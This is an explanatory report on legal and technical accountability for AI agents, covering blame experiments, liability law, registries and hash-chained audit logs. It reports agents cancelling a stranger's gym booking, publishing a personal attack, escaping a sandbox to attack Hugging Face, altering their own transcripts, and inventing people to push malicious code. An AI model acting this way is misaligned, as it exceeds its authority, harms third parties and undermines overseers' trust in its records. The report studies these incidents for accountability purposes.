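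The larger difference was in how the agents responded. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four AI models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. A principal who replaces a reluctant employee with a compliant AI agent therefore loses someone who might have refused to cheat. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, but somebody would have to write such a ban for every task.

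These results are more worrying alongside those of Carro and Lagnado. A user who orders an AI to commit a crime gets a blame score of 87, but one who asks only for money and lets the AI choose the method gets 50. Vague instructions make people more willing to cheat, and they could also reduce the blame if someone finds out. This gives a principal who wants a dishonest result a reason not to ask how the agent will get it. However, Carro and Lagnado described an innocent request, and observers might be much less forgiving if they suspected that the user had been vague on purpose. People may also behave differently when their jobs are at stake than they did in the die game, where the most anyone could gain was about 50 cents.

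A manager can set an ambitious target and leave the method to an agent, while a more junior employee at the same company has to explain the result to whoever complains.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems they used in their jobs. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five did other work that AI systems directed or steered, such as restaurant shifts and recruitment. Most of these systems were narrower than today's agents, but they raised the same question of who makes decisions and who is accountable for them.

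The doctors used AI to flag possible problems in scans or suggest diagnoses. They made the final decision and accepted responsibility for it. They complained mostly about practical problems, such as the software not warning them when a poor-quality scan made its advice less reliable.

The bank staff had much less control. Software approved or refused loans, and the staff told customers the result. One said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another recalled two friends who had applied in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and refused the other, and all he could do was apologise. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had failed to account for what mattered in these cases, but it gave them little opportunity to add what they knew.

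Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". The role is nearly the reverse of Schiavi's proposed "human-of-record", who authorises what an agent may do and can shut it down. The bank worker must explain decisions but can't authorise anything. This is only part of accountability under Bovens's definition, because a customer can question the worker but can't discipline him. The interviews do not show that any of these workers lost a job or a bonus over a decision the software made.

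In the third group, workers could disagree with the system but had to justify doing so. A recruitment director said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Restaurant workers described a visitor who came to check that they were following the scheduling software. A company could truthfully say that these people were free to reject the system's advice. The loan experiments suggest that if the recruitment director follows a bad recommendation, others will hold him largely responsible, even though his colleagues expected him to follow it.

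The bank workers wanted to know which facts had led to a refusal and what the customer could change to get a different answer. This information would have helped customers too. In a design exercise after the interviews, finance workers sketched explanations for customers to read. Better explanations would make the worker's job more honest but would not give her any say in the decision.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. All the workers with the least control over decisions came from banks, so their difficulties may have as much to do with lending as with AI. The researchers did not speak to the managers who chose the systems, who might have had good reasons for preventing staff from overriding loan decisions, such as stopping them from favouring people they knew.

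### From vignettes to employers and courts

Participants in the experiments know who did what, but in a real case that is often the main thing in dispute. Blame differed by 37 points depending on whether the user ordered the hacking or only asked for money, but an employer or court would first have to find out which the user had done.

Lay judgments probably matter most where people decide quickly and with few facts, such as in news coverage, customer complaints and conversations among colleagues. They are a weaker guide to how professional investigators assign blame. In Tempe, the NTSB investigated much more than the driver's distraction, because its job is to find out why she was distracted and why the car depended on her.

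Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, and Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when both the driver and the car had erred. The Benavides jury put two thirds of the responsibility on the driver but still ordered Tesla to pay heavy damages. One verdict isn't enough to test the prediction, especially since the jurors had heard detailed evidence about Tesla's design and marketing, which people reading a short vignette don't get.

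Participants could give an AI 74 points of blame, but a court also has to deal with the fact that an AI can't pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asks mock jurors to divide fault with the AI on the list, then removes it to see who receives its share. It calls the result "blame leakage" and connects it with Elish's crumple zone. In a real case, the share could go to the user, the developer or even the victim. Most of the experiments don't make people choose among them, so a high score for the AI tells us little about whom they would hold to account.

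There is even less evidence about employers, who decide most cases like the retailer's. Nyilasy and colleagues measured what people said about responsibility, not whether they would warn or dismiss anyone. An employer also has a stake in the outcome, since it usually chose the system and may prefer to blame the person using it. A useful experiment would describe an incident like the lost supplier payment to real managers, tell only some of them who had set the agent's permissions, and ask them all whom they would discipline and what they would change.

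## Who must answer in law when an AI agent does harm

An AI agent has no money and can't go to prison, so when one does harm, a person or company has to answer for it in law. There are often several candidates. A small incident at an Australian gym is a good test of the main legal rules because at least three parties could plausibly have prevented it.

### The stranger on the waiting list

Andrew, an Australian, had his AI agent book him a place in a popular gym class. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into an agent, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, first reported the story on 10 August 2026, and The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells it in detail.

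The agent found that the gym's booking system would let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that, as a test, it had cancelled the first person's place, which moved Andrew up to third. Andrew told it to undo this, but it couldn't. The system checked for permission before letting a user book a class or join a waiting list for someone else, but not before letting them cancel someone else's place. The stranger could only rejoin at the back, and nobody seems to have told them they had lost their place.

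Published accounts differ on the order of events, which would matter to a court. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the cancellation after Andrew asked to move up the list. According to The Next Web, ABC reported that the first cancellation came before he asked, in which case his request can't have caused it. The stranger lost only a place on the waiting list, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, though some coverage said it was a place in the class itself. The Directorate adds that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal.

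Andrew was the principal, the deployer and the supervisor, so this case is simpler than most. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC that "only a legal person can be liable at law", which excludes the agent. He still listed four possible defendants: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the vulnerable booking system. He considers it an open question in Australia which of them would be liable.

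### How each rule would apply

Negligence is carelessness that causes someone foreseeable damage. A claim against Andrew would depend on what he could have expected when he set the agent to work. Few people would guess that a request to book a gym class could end with a stranger losing their place. But if Andrew already knew that the agent had got round the limit on advance bookings, he had some warning. Asking it to get him to the top of the list then looks less innocent, since the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. The security researcher Florian Roth made a similar point. If the warning came only after the cancellation, it would not count against Andrew.

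The company behind the booking software is easier to criticise. It left out an ordinary security check, and it could have foreseen that somebody might abuse the gap without knowing anything about AI. To bring a claim against Anthropic or OpenClaw's developers, the stranger would have to identify carelessness in how they tested or safeguarded their software, and the stranger has no way of knowing how they did either.

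The stranger would also struggle to show a loss. Courts award damages for negligence mainly for injury or damage to property. They are reluctant to award them for purely financial losses, and losing a place in a queue is hardly even a financial loss. The retailer's supplier is in a much stronger position because it can rely on its contract.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer took every care. But a program is not an employee. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", according to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026). A court that followed it would treat the agent as Andrew's tool and ask whether he had used it carelessly. If he had been booking classes for his employer's staff, the employer would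 be liable for harm caused by his carelessness, but not for harm caused by the agent's errors alone.

Some legal scholars want the law to treat harm done by AI agents more like harm done by human ones. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce the care people owe. Under a full equivalent of vicarious liability, the retailer would pay for its agent's mistakes as it would for a clerk's, and nobody would need to prove that the employee had supervised the agent badly.

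Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage that a defective product causes, often without proof of carelessness. The stranger could argue that an agent which removes other people from waiting lists is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Anthropic could reply that it does not make OpenClaw, the software that connected Claude to the gym's system. OpenClaw's developers could reply that the model chose to run the test. In many places, lawyers can still argue about whether software is a product.

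Strict liability in its broadest form makes someone pay for harm even if they took care and nothing was defective. Courts in England and America have long applied such a rule to people who keep wild animals. With it, the stranger would not have to prove that anyone did wrong, but lawmakers would still have to decide who pays. If users were strictly liable, Andrew would have to pay for harm he neither wanted nor expected. To make developers liable, lawmakers would have to choose between Anthropic and the people behind OpenClaw, or split the damages between them.

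### Why the law of human agents works poorly on software

Lawyers have centuries of experience with people who act for others, such as brokers, trustees and company directors. Agency law sets out what these agents owe the people they act for, called principals, and when the principals must answer for them. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses agency law and economists' work on delegation to examine whether the usual ways of controlling human agents would also work on AI agents. Kolt does not argue that agency law applies directly to AI.

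A principal can offer a human agent incentives, such as a share of the profits or the threat of a fine. These work because people want money, but an AI agent does not get richer when its user does. Developers might be able to train agents to care about their own resources, but as the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out, this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents tend to do harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty.

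The gym agent doesn't fit that last point very well, because it found the flaw quickly and served Andrew too faithfully. Another part of Kolt's article describes its failure better. An agent that reliably pursues one person's goals can still leave everyone else worse off, so Kolt thinks agents should take account of wider interests too.

Monitoring is the second tool. Kolt expects it to be expensive when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and difficult when the quality of the work is hard to judge, as with many business decisions. Kolt quotes the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see a "basic tautological challenge" in having people monitor systems that are supposed to outperform them. The low rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands supports their point. Kolt considers AI monitors promising but risky, because they can fail in the same ways as the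 agents they monitor, and a failure could spread widely once people rely on them. Even when monitoring identifies a problem, somebody still has to act on it.

Enforcement against AI agents is also difficult. A principal can dismiss a human agent, a court can fine or imprison them, and other people can refuse to deal with them. Shutting down an AI agent, however, may be costly if a business depends on it, or difficult if the agent resists. Fines, prison and disgrace don't deter something that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. Kolt warns, though, that an agent trained to value its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

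All of these are problems with disciplining the AI itself. The people and companies behind it do care about money, prison and their reputations, as Citigroup presumably did when regulators fined it. Kolt's analysis is therefore best read as an argument for aiming the law at humans. Kolt reaches the same conclusion, proposing that liability depend on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

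This test is a sensible way to compare defendants, but it doesn't settle who should be liable in the gym case. Andrew could have restricted his agent, but he probably has modest means. The booking company could have prevented the harm with one extra check. Anthropic has by far the most money and can change the model's behavior for every user at once, but it had no control over how Andrew set up OpenClaw.

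Kolt also warns against copying agency law too literally. A principal's liability depends partly on how much they control the agent, so, as Oliver notes, a user could reduce their liability by controlling the agent less. Another rule in the Restatement helps by holding principals liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent. But it covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behavior is hard to predict.

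Agency law holds specialists to a higher standard of care, so by analogy a medical agent would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same medical task. Kolt worries that large developers would then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies with less to spend on safety.

### What current law settles

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In California's civil courts, this rules out the excuse Nissenbaum called blaming the computer. The section began as bill AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

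The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had won by blaming the AI, but it described one who had tried. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because he should have applied before flying, and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02.

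Courts have decided very few cases like Moffatt's. His is also a weak precedent, because the tribunal handles small claims and the chatbot gave out wrong information but took no action. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits over harm that people blame on ChatGPT, but those too are mostly about what a chatbot told people.

AB 316 leaves defendants with most of their other arguments. They can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how far other people were at fault. Business groups had feared that the bill would block such evidence, and legislators amended it in September 2025 to make clear that it would not.

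If the gym had been in California and the stranger had sued, Andrew could not have argued that his agent did it by itself. He could have argued that he had no way to foresee it, which is nearly the same defense in a form the law allows. He could also have blamed the booking company for the missing check, Anthropic for the model, and OpenClaw's developers for letting the model act so freely, and each of them could have blamed the others and him. AB 316 ensures that there is always a person or company to sue, but it does not specify which one. If the court found that nobody had been careless, the stranger would lose a negligence claim against all of them.

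The argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm will probably get weaker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, and over 1,200 used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, thinks the next organisation in OpenAI's position will find it harder to say it could not have known. The gym incident took place on 30 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page, so Andrew could argue this more easily than someone who sets up the same agent today.

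The European Union has gone further for products with a new Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defective agent even if it wasn't careless. Injured people often can't show how complex software failed, so courts may order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

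The directive would not have helped the stranger, even in Europe. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use for work, but not a lost place on a gym's waiting list or the supplier's missing $30,000. It also exempts non-commercial free and open-source software, which might include OpenClaw but not a paid model. In most cases a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which leaves some room to argue that a harm was unforeseeable.

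### Bills before the US Congress

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather leave AI safety to lawsuits than write new rules, but experts doubt that US law covers agents that go beyond what anyone asked of them. Criminal law is especially hard to apply because hacking offences usually require that somebody meant to break in.

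Senators discussed the problem at a hearing on 30 September 2026. Josh Hawley, the Republican chair, called for new AI regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

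This AI Agent Accountability Act would hold operators and developers to different standards, according to the Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable if they knew the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Andrew would probably not be liable unless he knew his agent would act this way. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities and could hardly claim to know nothing about them, so a case against it would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. This division seems fair, since developers know far more than users about what their models can do. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that chose the wrong bank account.

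The similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, is a different bill and is mainly about competition. According to a summary from his office (2026), it would open online platforms to AI agents, let users switch freely between agents, and give each agent a duty of loyalty to its user. That duty would not have protected the stranger, because cancelling their place served Andrew, at least in the narrow sense of moving him up the list. Warner's June draft also included protections against the misuse of agents and required agents to show websites that they had valid authorisation. Those provisions might have helped more, although the gym lacked a check on what users could do to other people's bookings, not on whether the agent had permission to act for Andrew.

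Two other bills would make it easier to sue. The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is meant to help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The stranger was such a third party, with no contract with Anthropic and no say in whether Andrew used its model. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against both developers and deployers. It would override state law only where the two conflict (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). None of these bills has become law.

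### Strict liability or liability for lack of care

Lawmakers who want companies to pay for their agents' harms still have to decide whether a company that took reasonable precautions should pay too.

The case for strict liability is mostly about who should pay for harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution, and its agent still does $1,000 of damage once in every 100,000 tasks. Under a negligence rule the victims bear that loss, while under strict liability the developer pays it, at an average of one cent per task. The developer can add that cent to its price, so that the people who benefit from the agent cover the cost of its mistakes. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for safety improvements that no court would have required.

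Strict liability also gives victims less to prove in court. To prove negligence, a victim has to find out how a company tested, released and monitored its agent, and compare this with a standard of good practice that hardly exists yet. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks this is less of an obstacle than it looks. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's software. A court could reason the same way about an agent that cancels a stranger's booking. Fault would be harder to infer with the research leader's email agent, because it gave a decent reason for each refusal and only the pattern of refusals was wrong.

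The argument for holding AI makers liable only when they are careless starts from the usefulness of agents. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Strict liability could also bankrupt volunteers who write open-source software, and it would make developers pay for what users do with settings the developers can't see. Kolt also cites a concern from the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey that making companies pay for harms they can't predict may not change their behavior as lawmakers intend.

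Negligence also requires a company accused of carelessness to explain what it did, an advantage that supporters of strict liability tend to overlook. Such an explanation is a large part of accountability in Bovens's sense. Under strict liability, a company must pay whether or not it was careless, so it can pay without explaining its conduct.

On balance, strict liability seems better for outsiders harmed by a commercial agent. They did not choose to rely on it and can't investigate it, and the company that sells or deploys it can spread the cost. Courts could still let that company recover money from a careless user. A negligence rule seems fairer to individuals like Andrew, who can't inspect a model or easily insure themselves against what it might do. Neither rule would have helped the stranger much, since few people would sue over a place on a waiting list, and the stranger may not know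 what happened.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

A group at Harvard has proposed treating some agents more strictly than others. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society took the idea from medieval English law on animals, as Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains. People at the time kept most dogs freely, regulated dangerous ones through their owners, tolerated wild foxes and killed wolves. The group sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether anyone can answer for them:

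| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly does |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | "Pomeranian", such as a city's advice chatbot: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | "Fox", such as an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed: the law mostly tolerates it |
| **High risk** | "Pit bull", such as a system that prioritises emergency patients: closer regulation, with a liable owner | "Wolf", such as a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents: regulators may have nobody to hold liable |

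The proposal usefully treats the lack of an owner as a danger in itself. If a high-risk agent with no owner counts as a wolf, people who want to run powerful agents have a reason to make sure somebody visibly answers for them.

The animal comparison is harder to apply to an agent with many uses. Andrew's agent seems like a Pomeranian because it had an owner and an apparently harmless job, yet it found and exploited a security flaw within an evening. Its risk depended on what it could access, and the same agent would have been far more dangerous if connected to a hospital's appointments. Classifying particular deployments would therefore work better than classifying models. Farrar also describes the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but those agents were more like escaped dogs, since they had an obvious owner in OpenAI.

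Another rule from older animal law fits Andrew's case rather well. An owner was liable for a dog's bite, without further proof of carelessness, if they already knew the dog was inclined to bite. Under this rule, Andrew's liability would depend on whether he knew about the first breach of the booking rules before the agent cancelled the stranger's place.

### When the law requires an overseer

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent harm by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that decide who gets a loan, a job or a place at a school, but not those that book gym classes or tidy supplier records. The provider, which is usually the developer, must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's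 output. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. After August 2026, Axios reported that the EU had begun to enforce other parts of the Act, but that the rules for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect.

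The Act is right to require that overseers have competence, training and authority. Someone with real authority to override an AI system would be in a much better position than the American bank staff who could only apologise for their system's decisions. But authority is harder to document than competence and training. A bank could send an employee on a course, give her a stop button and enter her name in a file, and still expect her to approve 200 decisions a day without holding up the queue. If one of those decisions turned out to be unlawful, the bank's file would record that a trained person had been in charge, even though she had little practical authority to stop it.

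The Act fines providers and deployers, not the individual overseer. However, it does not stop an employer from disciplining her or a prosecutor from charging her under ordinary criminal law, as Arizona prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez. If that happened, the law would have helped create a moral crumple zone, because it requires the company to put a person next to the machine but lets the company decide how much real power she has.

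The same thing could happen to private users. After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended that people have a human review and approve what their agents do. Suppose Andrew had followed this advice, and his agent had asked him to approve a command called "cancelReservation" after a dozen routine requests. He could easily have clicked yes, as most of Anthropic's testers did with plainly dangerous commands. The stranger would still have lost their place, and Andrew's approval would have become the best evidence against him.

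Lawmakers could reduce this risk by tying an overseer's liability to her actual power, much as the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to control the limits on the trades they are liable for. The AI Act requires overseers to have "authority", so an employee who never had any can at least cite that requirement. The UK goes further for self-driving cars by giving immunity to the person in the driver's seat, but employees who supervise AI agents generally have no similar protection.

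## What agent registries and audit logs can and cannot prove

Rules about who pays for an agent's harm are of little use to a victim who can't find out whose agent it was. Scott Shambaugh had this problem in February 2026, when an agent attacked him online for rejecting its code.

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the program Andrew used to book his gym class. It proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib through an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Shambaugh turned the code down. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib requires human involvement in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

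Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story using quotes that an AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Readers knew whom to complain to, the site admitted the error and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh thought this showed accountability working, but there was nobody to complain to about MJ Rathbun.

Shambaugh could still see from the account's public GitHub activity that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. That pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but it can't show whether a person had told the software to attack.

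The deployer came forward some days later, still anonymously, and said that the agent wrote the post without instructions and that nobody reviewed it before it appeared. The deployer had switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. The deployer also shared the agent's "soul" file, which set its personality and included the line "Don't stand down". But the agent could edit this file, and the deployer did not know when that line had appeared.

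Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are one victim's guesses, though he gives detailed reasons for them. A dated history of the soul file and a copy of the deployer's messages could have settled much of the uncertainty, if there were a way to verify that the deployer had not altered them.

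### Identifiers and registries

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and their owners traceable, and that require platforms to enforce this. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already worked out many of the basic ideas with colleagues.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes agent identifiers, which are labels showing that an AI agent is involved in an interaction. The deployer attaches the label to some of the agent's outputs, such as purchases, and it need only be visible to certain people. The simplest label doesn't show which agent was involved, but a unique one does, and it can link an action to the agent's user, deployer and developers. It can also come with an "agent card" containing further information.

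*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) applies identifiers to single running copies of a system, such as one chat session. Similarly, each Boeing 747 has its own identity, but people can also look up facts about all 747s. Chan thinks identifiers are most justified when a system can take actions with large effects, such as making a payment or contacting a person.

An identifier could also help people respond to an incident. Operating systems number each running program so that an administrator can stop one without stopping the rest, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests treating agents the same way. Shambaugh needed this less than he needed a way to trace MJ Rathbun's account to a person, because GitHub could have suspended the account without knowing anything else about it.

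An agent registry would link an AI system to the person who operates it. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a public page and a number, such as AICID-5282-9748-4313-4513. At a minimum, its record should give its name, its type, the model and version it runs on, its human operator and the works it has contributed to. A journal could ask for the number when it receives a paper. The operator's name is useful only if someone has checked that this person exists and has agreed to the role.

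Organisations would also need to recognise each other's identifiers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) builds on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people use one company's account to log in to another's website. The paper distinguishes local identifiers from global ones. If the retailer numbered its agents from 1 to 50, a supplier's bank could not identify them from those local numbers alone. A global identifier would work anywhere on the internet, and the retailer's login system could match it to the local number and confirm that the agent exists.

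*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) is a reference work about products, not a registry. It covers 30 widely used agents under six headings, including autonomy, evaluation and safety. It might be useful to someone choosing an agent, but it could not have helped Shambaugh find out who was running one particular copy of OpenClaw.

Almost none of this has a track record with AI agents. Chan's papers are proposals, and AICID is still in alpha. There seems to be no published test of whether identifiers help people trace a harmful act by an agent. EU rules already require trading firms to identify the algorithm behind each order, but those firms have a regulator that can inspect their records.

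### Following an action back to a person

Suppose the retailer had kept good records on the night its agent changed the supplier's bank details. When the supplier complained about the missing payment, an investigator could have traced the change in five steps:

1. **Action.** The supplier database shows that the account number changed at 2:14 a.m., along with the old and new numbers.
2. **Agent identifier.** The change carries the label of a subagent that compares records with invoices.
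3. **Chain of delegation.** The log shows that a main agent launched the subagent while working on the employee's request to tidy the records.
4. **Deployer.** The main agent's identifier belongs to the retailer.
5. **Named person.** The registry gives the employee as the person who requested the work, and a manager in the IT department as the person who let the agent edit bank details.

The retailer's list of agents had a single "owner" column, so it identified only the employee. Separate columns for who requests the work, who sets the permissions and who can shut the agent down would take up little more space and show who can answer questions about each.

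This trace is fairly easy because it stays inside one company. The gym case is harder, since the booking system presumably recorded only that someone logged in as Andrew had cancelled a place. If the system had required an agent identifier, the gym could at least have known whether a program or a customer cancelled it.

### Where the trace breaks

People who want to cause trouble won't register their agents, and many others won't bother. Shambaugh points out that anyone can run an open-source model on their own computer, where no AI company can monitor it. Platforms could turn away unregistered agents, but they would first have to tell agents apart from people. Accounts that seem to be agents may also be run by people. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

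An agent can also carry somebody else's identifier, because a plain number is easy to copy. Digital signatures make this harder. The deployer signs the agent's requests with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against a matching public key in the registry. But someone who steals the secret key can sign requests too, so a valid signature proves only that the signer had the key. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys, though that key gave access only to public models.

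One agent may use several identities, and several agents may share one. Both happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network but had also given them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. AISI could work out which agent did what because it had a transcript of each run, but this would have been much harder for someone who could see only the accounts.

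A chain of delegation may work least well when agents take direction from agents that did not launch them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July organised themselves partly in this way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that one agent, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the agents' unauthorised message board. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that originated with this coordinator. A record of who launched whom would correctly lead to OpenAI, but would not show how the agents organised the attack.

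The agents had chosen their own names, which also caused confusion. METR's investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name. Every agent in this attack belonged to OpenAI. If agents from fifty companies had met on the same message board instead, each company could have traced its own agent and still blamed the coordinator's owner.

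### What an audit log has to contain

An identifier can establish who is accountable for an agent, but not what the agent did or why. That requires an audit log, which records each action as it happens, along with the agent's inputs and the authority it acted under.

For the lost payment, the log would need to record the time of the change, both account numbers, and the old invoice that the agent relied on. It would also need to record the permission the agent used, the model version, and the instructions the agent had that night. Shambaugh's case shows why past versions of the instructions matter, since nobody could tell whether a person or the agent had added "Don't stand down".

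Instructions can also reveal other people's mistakes. In some of AISI's runs, staff set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. A log of only the agents' actions would have left out this error. AISI does not think the error fully explains what happened, because some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

### How chained hashes reveal tampering

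A company that keeps its own log can also alter it. One way to expose alterations is to chain the entries together using a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

A simplified example shows the effect. Each log entry is a number, and the system computes its fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by seven, adding the new entry and keeping the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is zero.

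| Entry | Original value | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes entry 2 to 406 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 212 | 212 |
| 2 | 405 | 889 | 890 |
| 3 | 118 | 341 | 348 |

Entry 3 still has the value 118, but its fingerprint has changed, and every later fingerprint would change too. In this toy version, a forger could hide the edit by also changing entry 3 to 111, which brings the fingerprint back to 341. With a good hash function, finding such a substitute would take impractically long.

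The forger can more easily recalculate every fingerprint after the edit. A company that controls the whole log can do this, and the new chain will look consistent. To make such changes detectable, the company can send its latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor, every hour. The auditor can't read the log from a fingerprint, but if the company later rewrites an entry made before that fingerprint was sent, the new chain won't match the auditor's copy.

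Even then, the company could change entries made since the last hourly fingerprint. The chain also provides no evidence of events that were never logged. If the retailer's agent changed the supplier database by a route that bypassed the logging software, the change would be missing from the log even though the chain was intact.

An entry can also be false when the software writes it. METR found that OpenAI's agents had made small alterations to parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A hash chain would preserve a false entry just as it would a true one, so it matters a great deal that the agent can't interfere with the logging system. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect tools for observing agents as carefully as other critical security systems.

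### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risky situations and monitor the system after its release. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, these duties do not apply yet.

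The Act mostly leaves open what counts as an event worth recording. It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, whose logs must include when each use began and ended, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't require hash chains or cryptographic fingerprints of the logs held by an outsider.

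The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. In August 2026 Anthropic found that an early version of one of its models had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a test the previous January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The Act would not have covered that test, but a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs of the break-in left by August.

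### Why the agent's own explanation is weaker evidence

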